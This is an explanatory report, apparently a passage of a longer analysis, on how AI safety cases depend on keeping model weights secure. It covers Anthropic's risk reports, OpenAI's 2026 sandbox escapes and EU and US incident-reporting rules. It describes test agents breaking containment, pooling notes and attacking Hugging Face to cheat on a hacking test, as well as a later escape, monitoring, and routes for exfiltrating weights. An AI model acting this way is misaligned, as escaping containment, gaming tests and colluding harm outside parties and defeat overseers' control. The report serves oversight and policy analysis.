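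Anthropic considers the sixth route unlikely for two reasons. The first is that the weights are hard to steal. This relies on Anthropic's security programme, which still does not cover defending against well-equipped states or insiders with access, even though either could be the first thief. The second is that the thief would have to make the model generally available without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. Anthropic might be able to shut down a public website, but not copies of the weights that people had already downloaded. Some of the supporting text is redacted and may contain a better answer.

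Anthropic presents the evidence for its security programme in an appendix, which describes ten controls, including limits on data leaving its systems, a two-person rule and a requirement that privileged users log in again every hour. The appendix includes no test results or audit findings. For the misuse claim, by contrast, Anthropic reports an average of more than 100 active testers a month and rewards of up to $45,000 for a universal jailbreak. It knows of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025, and admits that it took longer than it had hoped to fix the ones its testers found.

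Anthropic also gives a new reason for excluding sophisticated insiders and the most capable states, which is that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In 2025, its explanation was that the model wouldn't help these attackers. The new reason is more candid, but it is a weaker reason for a reviewer to ignore them, since an attacker a company can't stop may still be dangerous.

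For the older models under ASL-2, Anthropic argues that they would add little risk even if attackers had full access to them. This inability argument covers theft, so it doesn't need S. The argument about new kinds of chemical and biological weapons is also an inability argument, but a more fragile one. Anthropic rates this risk as low because Claude Opus 4.6 isn't capable enough. However, it notes that it deliberately removed some training data to reduce dangerous capabilities, which lowered the model's test performance somewhat. It adds that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo this by further training. The test results may therefore understate what a stolen copy could do. Anthropic doesn't claim to stop some of the attackers best able to restore the lost capability, yet this argument partly depends on S holding against them.

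The second Risk Report appeared in August 2026 and, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), covers events up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog post, describes a weight-security appendix much like February's. The same main groups are out of scope, and Anthropic adds that no leading AI developer can currently stop them. Anthropic also redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Readers therefore can't rely fully on any of the ten, although it is sensible to keep the details of a weakness from attackers.

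Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent. As rud.is reports, one reason is that the company keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies. Another is that attackers gain more from better models than defenders do. The third is that stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison as Anthropic strengthens its misuse safeguards, checking customers more carefully and making it harder to copy a model's abilities from its answers. Progress on the misuse claim can therefore make the security claim harder to keep true.

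Two of Anthropic's 2026 models show how much can depend on weight security. Claude Fable 5 is available to the public, while access to Claude Mythos 5 is by invitation because of its hacking ability. According to rud.is, the two models have identical weights and differ in how much their classifiers block. If so, anyone who stole the public model's weights would also have the restricted model.

The original reason for excluding well-resourced attackers has also weakened. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, in August, Anthropic said its models might significantly help the groups it worries about in connection with new weapons. These are moderately resourced teams with expert support, and some could be state programmes. In February, Anthropic had recommended security at roughly SL4 for models that could significantly help such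 teams. In May, it changed the threshold to models that "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and it says its models don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the change was meant to track the threat more closely, which may be right. But its models may now help some of the attackers whom the security claim excludes, and the recommendation for stronger security doesn't yet apply.

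thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomes the new policy's recommendation that the industry protect against insiders up to and including a company's chief executive. A safety case can't use that recommendation as evidence for S, since the Risk Reports show that Anthropic has not reached that level.

The August report also shows how a company can be wrong about its own controls. According to rud.is, from May 2025 to April 2026 outside contractors who gave feedback on Claude's answers used it without the classifiers that block biological content. About 50,000 contractors, vetted only by the firms that hired them, had about 133 million exchanges with Claude. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. Its February report,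 published during that period, had described two large groups of users who were exempt from the classifiers and said a few hundred other users were exempt.

The reward programme couldn't have found this fault, because its testers attack the classifiers and the contractors' traffic never went through them. The misuse claim had this fault even though it has more published evidence than the security claim, which is a strong reason to want more than a list of controls for the security claim. A reviewer might ask, for instance, how many accounts can reach the weights and when somebody last compared that number with the written policy.

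### What outside reviewers saw

METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of a separate Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. That report has a section on weight security, but Anthropic limited the report to harm caused largely by the model's own actions and excluded deliberate harm by people. Someone could therefore agree with the report's conclusion without judging whether criminals could steal the weights.

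METR's other review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), covers the part of the February Risk Report about AI systems automating research. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but thought Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of a substantial speed-up before full automation. This shows that outside review can find gaps in an argument, but neither review covered the chapter on known chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic argues that theft is unlikely.

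Auditors and penetration testers have seen some of the security evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published what they found. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer. By August the Trust had not requested one, according to The Next Web. Such a reviewer could read the redacted caveats and report whether the ten controls support the claim.

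### What separate scores can show

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, outside researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The scheme separates "containment measures", which are security controls to stop the model from being stolen or escaping, from "deployment measures" such as filters and monitoring. A third category, "assurance processes", covers positive evidence of safety where the other two aren't enough.

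Scoring containment separately stops a company from hiding weak security behind a long account of its classifiers. For example, all 12 policies in METR's comparison include deployment measures, but only 11 include weight security. The exception is the policy of Naver, a South Korean internet company. A combined "safeguards" category would have hidden this difference.

But separate scores don't show whether one kind of measure depends on the other. In a simple scheme with two equally weighted criteria, a company that scores 80 for deployment and 0 for containment has the same average as one that scores 40 for each. The separate scores show that the first company has promised nothing about theft, but its deployment score isn't reduced, even though a thief could run the stolen model without the company's filters. Using the lower of the two scores would fix this example, but it could unfairly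 penalise a company whose models are too weak to be dangerous even without safeguards, and which may have good reason to spend little on containment. Whether one measure depends on the other varies with the safety claim, so a score for a whole policy can't capture it.

Stelling and colleagues score whether a policy contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, and they caution that companies may not follow their written policies. A high containment score would therefore be poor evidence for S.

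Their scheme is more useful as a guide to what companies should write. It pairs a measure of risk, such as a score on a biology test, with a measure of how well the controls work. If the risk measure passes a threshold, the controls must reach a matching level, and the company should explain why that level keeps the remaining risk acceptable. A company that did this for its classifiers would have to consider people who never encounter them because they use a stolen copy of the model. It could then require, at the same threshold, both that novices can't get round the classifiers on the service and that specified attackers can't obtain a copy that novices could use. The explanation would have to cover both requirements, including the risk from the states and insiders whom the security team had left out.

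## OpenAI's failed sandbox and the safety claims that rested on it

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Containment failed, but OpenAI's weights were not stolen. The models kept running on OpenAI's computers while their commands got out. OpenAI had relied on isolation much as a developer with API safeguards relies on the weight-security premise (S), so the incident is a real example of a safety claim that depended on a security premise that failed.

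### How the isolation failed

OpenAI runs the actions of a model under test in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. The models were working as *agents*, using software tools to carry out long tasks step by step. Many had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service that was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began using this service in May to leave each other notes, and had reached the internet through it by 26 May. In late June, agents gained administrator control of the service, and on 4 July their activity crashed it.

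OpenAI closed the routes to the internet that it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got back online through a previously unknown weakness. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July to look for answers to their test, ExploitGym. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI found the agents' activity after an alert on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day.

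The premise that the sandbox isolated the agents had therefore been false for about six weeks before the break-in, and some people at OpenAI had reason to doubt it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging notes and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with the crash in July didn't know how significant this was. On 27 June, on-call staff traced another alert to the test and advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. If one person had been responsible for the premise, the team that saw the problem in May would at least have known whom to tell.

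The repairs in early July were evidence that agents couldn't use the old routes again. To resume the tests safely, OpenAI also needed evidence that the agents had no other route, but they found one within about a day.

### What depended on the sandbox

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, the standing instructions that tell models to stay within bounds, or the automatic review of risky actions. It also did not monitor the models' written reasoning during the test. There is good reason to test models this way, because a classifier that blocked every answer would make a dangerous model look harmless. But it meant that the safety of the test depended almost entirely on the sandbox, so OpenAI was in effect relying on the conditional conclusion that the models were safe to test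 if the sandbox held.

The agents took credentials and private code from Hugging Face, which disproved the claim that the test would not harm outsiders. The sandbox's failure also meant that the test's scores could not be relied on to show what each model could do alone. Most agents had found the correct answers by cheating, which would make a model look more capable than it was. The agents also pooled their discoveries, which is more worrying for an inability argument because a test designed for isolated agents may understate what a group can do. The safety claim for OpenAI's public service was largely unaffected, since the service had its own safeguards and didn't rely on this sandbox.

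OpenAI later measured what the missing safeguards might have achieved. ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also replayed the July activity with its new monitoring switched on. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay may overstate how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI had used hindsight from its investigation to help its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour, and it is weaker evidence about behaviour nobody has seen before.

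### What stopped and what restarted

The table shows how OpenAI's restrictions changed between July and October. It draws on the incident report, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an August statement, and two later news reports (ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*). Reinforcement learning (RL) is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

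| Period in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | ExploitGym, and research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The public service; a more limited way to run code, restored fairly quickly |
| 23 to 29 July | All use of the research models behind most of the attack, and training of their derivatives | Other research, as OpenAI cleared each piece of work |
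| Announced 18 August | RL training of the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned RL run, still on hold | Smaller training runs and tests, with safety research given priority |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Training restarted on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet |

Before starting the largest run, OpenAI wanted to use smaller ones to see how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment (that the models act as their developers intend). It gave no figure for how much evidence would be enough. Other work could resume once stronger isolation was in place and, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, monitoring of all RL training and tests that involved tools. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to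 run the models.

The shutdown also exposed a problem with keeping track of models. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything involving the research model's family was shut down and its weights were locked away. On 29 July, OpenAI shut down another, little-used version that it had since found. A developer arguing for S has the same problem, because it can't protect a copy of the weights it has forgotten about.

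On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access and contact an outside chatbot. The assumption that the sandboxes isolated the model had failed again, after two months of work on them. Monitoring worked much better than containment. Business Today reports that it flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to the agents came 11 days after they returned to the internet.

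OpenAI also responded better in September than in July. After the July crash, it resumed testing within days of fixing the known faults. In September, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, even though the escape involved only one model. A wider halt makes sense when a shared premise fails, because other runs may depend on the same faulty control.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training safety cases

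During the September pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

According to The Indian Express, the guidelines' three pillars are alignment training, containment and monitoring. They cover only RL training, not later use of a model inside or outside the company. The evidence for containment comes mainly from red-teaming. Developers would direct partly trained versions of their newest models to attack the sandboxes, the research infrastructure and every service a model could access during training, and fix whatever they found. The service that agents exploited in July would be an obvious target.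 A safety analysis would have to come first, because this red-teaming involves directing capable models to break out of containment.

The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve each case. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, each of these senior managers should be able to veto the run. Those in charge of the run should also answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This makes responsibility much clearer than it is for an assumption with no named owner. It also means that people who want the run to go ahead are responsible for arguing that it is safe, but the head of safety's veto partly offsets that. A research lead is unlikely to know whether a firewall works, so the company would still need someone with that expertise to answer for the containment claim.

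The blogger TheZvi thinks that fully implementing the guidelines would put OpenAI far ahead of current industry practice. But TheZvi worries that the guidelines rely on listing risks, and doubts that everything on the list would add up to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. This doubt again concerns the side-claim about completeness. Before July, a list of ways out of the sandbox might well have included an agent finding a software flaw but not hundreds of separate test runs sharing what they found.

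OpenAI has since connected these safety cases to the software that runs its models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, and the job needs Control Room's permission each time it asks the model for output. OpenAI can cut off a job within 35 seconds, and if Control Room fails, no job gets permission. In principle, OpenAI could use the links to find and stop every job whose safety case relies on a premise that has just failed. Raj describes only stopping individual jobs, but finding the dependent work is usually harder than stopping it.

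### Layers of protection and outside thieves

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a broader account of how it protects models during research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI describes four layers of protection and varies its reliance on each. During training, when it knows less about a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. Once a model has wider access, it relies more on alignment and controls on the surrounding system. An internal advisory group may review OpenAI's decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them.

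OpenAI says the July incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. If the layers of protection are independent, the safety argument can still hold when one fails, as it largely did in September when monitoring caught an escape that containment had failed to prevent. But the layers may share weaknesses. For example, a model that learned to hide its intentions could make both the alignment evidence and the monitoring less reliable.

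The guidelines and the November post are both mainly about what OpenAI's own models might do. Neither The Indian Express nor TheZvi lists protection against outsiders stealing weights among the guidelines' measures. The November post explains how sandboxes and network barriers limit what a model can reach, and the red teams it describes are OpenAI's own models trying to get out. Some of these controls would also hinder a thief, since it is harder to copy anything from a cluster with no internet connection. But to use them as evidence for S, OpenAI would need a further argument that barriers built to contain a model would also stop thieves. The barriers might not stop a dishonest employee, and they don't protect the copies of released models on customer-facing servers, which have to be reachable from outside.

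Outside reviewers may not fill this gap soon. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the first assignments for four independent assessors with deep access to OpenAI's systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest RL run, and the other three will study the models' behaviour, their inner workings and OpenAI's alignment tests. None of the assignments ITPro describes is to test containment or weight security.

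### Security that expires when models improve

The safety of OpenAI's hacking tests depended on whether the sandbox could contain the models, which in turn depended on how well the models could hack. Suppose a sandbox can contain only models that score 60 or lower on a test of hacking ability. If the developer's best model scores 45, the claim that the sandbox holds is true. If a new model scores 65 six months later, the claim becomes false, even though nobody has changed the sandbox and an audit of its firewalls and passwords would find no difference.

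OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. This suggests that the models had become too capable for the defences, but ordinary security failures also contributed. OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for the shared service, and staff had let the June test continue after an alert. A security premise can also become false because a new model is more inclined to attack the defences, even if it is no better at hacking. The research model that led the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common, and some had earned rewards.

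A developer needs to know how capable a model is to decide how strong the sandbox must be, but it needs a strong sandbox to find out safely. The first full test of a new model therefore relies on a guess about its capabilities. Developers can reduce the risk by starting with small tests, keeping the other safeguards on, and removing them only as the results justify it. OpenAI plans a similar approach, learning from smaller runs before starting its largest one.

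A date is therefore a poor way to say how long a premise about containment remains valid. Developers could instead claim that the sandbox holds against models up to a stated level of ability. Once a model passed that level, they would treat the claim as unsupported until the sandbox withstood attacks by that model. OpenAI's October post *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack its new offline environment. The findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. It is much better to find these flaws in a red-team exercise than in an incident, but if testers keep finding them, the sandbox probably has more.

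### How much of this applies to stolen weights

S can also expire when outsiders get better models. RAND's security levels refer to types of attacker, such as cybercrime syndicates at SL3. If a syndicate that once needed ten skilled hackers can now use AI agents to do the same work faster, it still falls under SL3, but last year's evidence that the developer could stop it may be out of date. In its incident report, OpenAI warns organisations to treat deliberate attacks by groups of AI agents as a credible near-term threat. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses, so security won't necessarily get worse overall, but the developer needs new evidence whenever a much stronger model becomes available to likely thieves.

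The thief could also be one of the developer's own models. This is an inference from the July events, since OpenAI has not reported that its agents copied any weights. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and obtained credentials for services including the one that stores its cloud secrets. It is unclear how close this brought them to any weights. OpenAI later moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and began changing the keys that protected them, which may have been a precaution. METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis of the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their analysis stops before the events that matter most for weight security.

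A model that can escape a sandbox can't necessarily steal weights, because stealing weights requires sending out far more data. An agent can attack another company with short commands. A network gap that lets through 10 kilobytes a second is enough for a conversation with a chatbot, but copying 2 terabytes of weights through it would take more than six years. Even at 10 megabytes a second, a thief would have copied less than half a per cent of the weights in the 15 minutes that OpenAI's monitoring took to flag the September escape. A limit on outgoing data like Anthropic's, combined with fast detection, could therefore protect the weights after containment has failed, provided that the model can't switch off the limit. The alert has to come before the copy is complete, because Control Room works only on OpenAI's own computers.

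However, the evidence for fast detection doesn't apply to every thief. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on reading a model's reasoning and inspecting its internal activity, neither of which is possible with a human thief. There might therefore be good evidence that OpenAI would notice a theft by its own agent, but not that it would notice one by an employee.

A developer arguing for S should therefore say whether its own models are among the attackers it has considered. An agent in training doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of attacker, because it already works inside the company's systems, like an employee, but may find new software flaws, like a well-funded outside hacker. If the developer excludes insiders with access from its security claim, as Anthropic does, a reader can't tell whether it has also excluded an AI agent with the same access.

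## What EU and US state rules require when weight security fails

After its sandbox failed, OpenAI decided for itself which work to stop and when to restart it. Regulators now have some say in such decisions. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have rules that cover the security of model weights and require developers to report certain incidents. They differ on whether a developer must report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. Only the EU's rules require the developer to revisit its argument that the model is safe.

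### The security goal in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The AI Office's *Code of Practice*, published in final form on 10 July 2025, describes one way to fulfil those duties. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. Companies can sign the Code or show by other means that they comply with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, and enforcement can include model recalls.

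Signatories commit to enough security to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable. The Code applies the same test to their safety measures, such as filters on requests and answers. A signatory therefore can't treat weight security as just a way to protect its trade secrets.

Each signatory to the Code must set a Security Goal that specifies the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the signatory expects. The Code defines non-state outsiders as a team comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The team has major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. Such a team is close to the criminal syndicates in RAND's SL3.

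Under the Code, insiders include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models that copy out their own weights. The word "including" in the Code introduces a minimum list. A signatory's security goal must therefore cover insiders with access, whom Anthropic's company standard leaves out, and the signatory's own AI agents. The Code doesn't name states, which would come under "other expected threat actors", so a signatory could leave them out by arguing that it doesn't expect them to attack.

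An appendix lists controls that the signatory must adopt or replace with something that achieves the same objective. One is a register of every device and location that holds the weights. A complete register would have included the version of its research model that OpenAI overlooked in July. The appendix also calls for limits on how fast data can leave, checks at least every six months on who and what can reach the weights, and frequent red-teaming where the risk warrants it. It requires independent security reviews only if the signatory's own expertise is inadequate.

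Under the Code, developers must protect a model until its weights are publicly available for download or securely deleted. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download. Neither rule specifies who must have published the weights. Under a literal reading, if a thief posted a model's weights online, its developer would no longer have to guard them, and less capable models at other companies would also be exempt. This makes some sense, because guarding a file that anyone can download achieves little. But the Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, so the AI Office might well reject the literal reading.

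### The justification and the conditions that end it

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report when it puts a model on the EU market. The report must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and set out the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions are, in effect, defeaters. Theft is an obvious candidate, because the Code lists vulnerability to theft among the possible sources of systemic risk, but no provision requires the signatory to include it. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for people circumventing the signatory's safety and security measures.

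Elsewhere in the report, the signatory describes its Security Goal, its controls and how they meet the goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. It must also compare the risk with its safety and security measures in place to the risk from the model at its full capability. This comparison resembles Clymer and colleagues' comparison of an assistant with and without safeguards, and it could give the AI Office a rough idea of how much harm a theft might add.

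The Code is clearer than the published templates about which copies of a model count when assessing risk. Its references to a model's risks include the risks from versions with few or no safeguards, and it defines "use" as use by the signatory or anyone else. The risk the signatory has to justify would therefore normally include the risk from a stolen copy with its refusals removed.

The signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include:

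- one of the listed conditions coming true;
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one;
- a material change in the model's capabilities, for instance through further training or new tools.

Under the second example, a theft from one company could oblige another to review its own report, perhaps because both rent servers from the same provider. For its most capable models, the signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each of these updates requires a full new risk assessment, although the signatory can reuse parts that still apply.

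### One theft, day by day

Suppose a developer sells access to a model whose safety depends on its classifiers. In its Model Report, the developer states that the safety justification would no longer hold if an unauthorised person obtained a usable copy of the weights. One Monday, the developer's security team discovers that a server sent a full copy to an unknown address two weeks earlier.

Those two weeks don't count towards the reporting deadline, which runs from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. But the deadline can start before the developer is certain, because a suspicion with "reasonable likelihood" is enough. The reporting rule refers to breaches that the model's involvement led to, which is slightly awkward wording for theft by an outsider. Such theft is still covered, because the Code's definition of exfiltration includes access to or transfer of the weights by any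 unauthorised actor.

The table uses invented dates for when the developer finishes its reassessment and resolves the incident. The other dates follow from the Code.

| Day | What happens | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday) | The security team finds the transfer | Investigate the theft and begin a full reassessment, because a listed condition has come true |
| 5 | The developer tells the AI Office | An initial report by this day, covering dates, known harm, the chain of events and the developer's response |
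| 33 and 61 | Nobody has identified the thief | Follow-up reports at least every four weeks, adding a root-cause analysis when available |
| 42 | The developer approves a new Model Report | Completion within "a reasonable amount of time", with no fixed deadline |
| 49 | The AI Office receives the new Model Report | Access within five business days of approval |
| 80 | The developer considers the incident resolved | Corrective measures against the harm and the related risks |
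| 140 | The developer closes its file with the AI Office | A final report within 60 days of resolution |

The developer would have two days to report that someone had used the stolen copy to cause serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and ten days to report a death.

The Code counts an incident as resolved once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm "if possible" and to assess and reduce the related risks. The developer could therefore send its final report while the thief still has the weights. This is probably unavoidable, since the developer might otherwise have to send follow-up reports for decades. But it means that the weight-security premise (S) isn't necessarily true again once an incident is resolved.

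### What the developer must redo or withdraw

The five-day report does not by itself affect the developer's right to offer the model. The duty to reassess has more force because, if the theft has materially undermined the justification, it requires the developer to assess the risks again and decide whether they are still acceptable.

If the developer finds that the risks are not acceptable, or can foresee that they soon won't be, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safety or security measures, and assess the risks again. Withdrawal under the Code therefore depends on the new assessment, not on the theft itself. The developer makes that assessment under its own criteria, but the AI Office can read the result and the Commission can enforce the Act.

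The weak point is the period between the theft and the new assessment. In the example, the developer knows on day 0 that its justification has failed but doesn't have a new one until day 42. A theft can put an unsafeguarded version into circulation immediately, yet the Code doesn't explicitly require the developer to mark the old justification as unsupported or pause the service in the meantime. The Code is stricter about deliberate changes, requiring a developer that wants to sell a more capable version to finish the new report before release.

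There are decent reasons not to require an automatic shutdown. Closing the API would cut off honest customers without affecting the stolen copy, and a company that expected to lose its main product after every theft would have less reason to look for thefts. But a developer could keep the service running and still warn the board, regulators and business customers that the old safety conclusion no longer has support.

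The Code does address one case in which a safety claim about one model depends on another model. A signatory can avoid some work on a new model by showing that it is "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. The older model can stop qualifying as a reference if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are no longer acceptable, which could happen after a theft. The signatory then has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped on the newer one. That is a long time to rely on a comparison with a model whose safety argument has failed.

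### Three state laws that wait for an injury

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

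Under SB 53, theft of the weights counts as a *critical safety incident* only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer in the example would therefore have nothing to report under this heading on day 0. If a criminal used the stolen copy on day 90 to make a poison that injured three people, the developer would have 15 days from discovering the incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. But the developer might never discover the incident, since even the police may not know which model the criminal used.

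SB 53 also sets a 24-hour deadline for warning the authorities about incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the deadline covers only a "critical safety incident", so on a literal reading it doesn't apply to a theft of weights until the theft has injured someone, even if others are in imminent danger.

If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the law requires the developer to report it even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This rule might cover a model that tricked its way past security to copy itself out, but it would not cover a human who stole the same weights.

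SB 53 defines an incident more broadly in its section on whistleblowers, where a theft that damages or destroys property also counts. The law protects staff who deal with the risk of such incidents, so the broader definition affects which employees it protects but not what the company has to report.

New York almost adopted a stricter rule. According to National Law Review, an earlier version of the state's RAISE Act included theft and escape of model weights among its incidents, without requiring an injury. Under the definition Willkie (2025) quotes, an incident that caused no critical harm still counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of such harm. The theft in the example would probably have qualified.

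New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the earlier definition with California's, including the requirement of death or injury. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

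Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The engrossed bill, which predates final passage, has the same injury requirement (Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that developers must notify the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours.

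| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Does a theft count if nobody is hurt? | Yes | No | No | No, in the engrossed bill |
| Who the developer tells | AI Office, within 5 days | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general, within 72 hours |
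| Outside audit | Security reviews if in-house expertise is inadequate | Not required | Not required | Annual, from 1 January 2028 |
| Effect of a theft on permission to deploy | Restriction or withdrawal if the risks become unacceptable | None | None | None in the reporting duty |

In New York, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not its security. A developer whose weights had been stolen could therefore keep operating, and any developer that failed to file could be fined $1,000 a day, however good its security.

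### Arguments about the injury requirement

One argument for requiring injury is that the state definitions also cover unauthorised access to the weights. Without an injury test, an engineer who opened the wrong folder might have caused a critical safety incident, and a small state office could receive hundreds of reports that need no action. This worry is reasonable, but the earlier New York wording already addressed it by requiring that the event show an increased risk of critical harm. That test would exclude the engineer's mistake but still cover the theft of a model that could help people make weapons.

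The worry that a report might reveal weaknesses to other attackers is a weak reason to keep a theft from the regulator, because California and New York already exempt incident reports from their public-records laws.

The injury requirement also delays the report until it is much less useful. In the first days after a theft, police might trace the thief, other developers could check for the same weakness, and health authorities could prepare for the harm the model makes easier. Of the four sets of rules, only the EU's guarantees a report early enough to help.

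State law can still penalise a developer for poor security before anyone is hurt. For example, a developer's published framework might promise that two people will approve every request to access the weights. If staff disable that check and a thief steals the weights as a result, the attorney general in California or New York could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, because the developer broke its own framework. Both states also prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knew about a theft but kept claiming that its safeguards kept the risk low might violate that ban.

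These penalties depend on someone discovering the violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group ARI, objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The objection is especially strong for weight theft, because the developer's service can keep running normally afterward.

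Illinois's audits may provide evidence about S from 2028. According to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, independent auditors will examine models' risks and the measures against them, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of each audit. How much anyone learns about S will depend on whether auditors test the controls around the weights or only read the policy that describes them. The audit duty could also change. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state must designate any federal rules that are at least as strict, and complying with those rules could then satisfy the corresponding state requirements.

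### How OpenAI assigns the duties

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the longer framework that the EU Code requires. The document shows how one company has translated both sets of rules into its own procedures.

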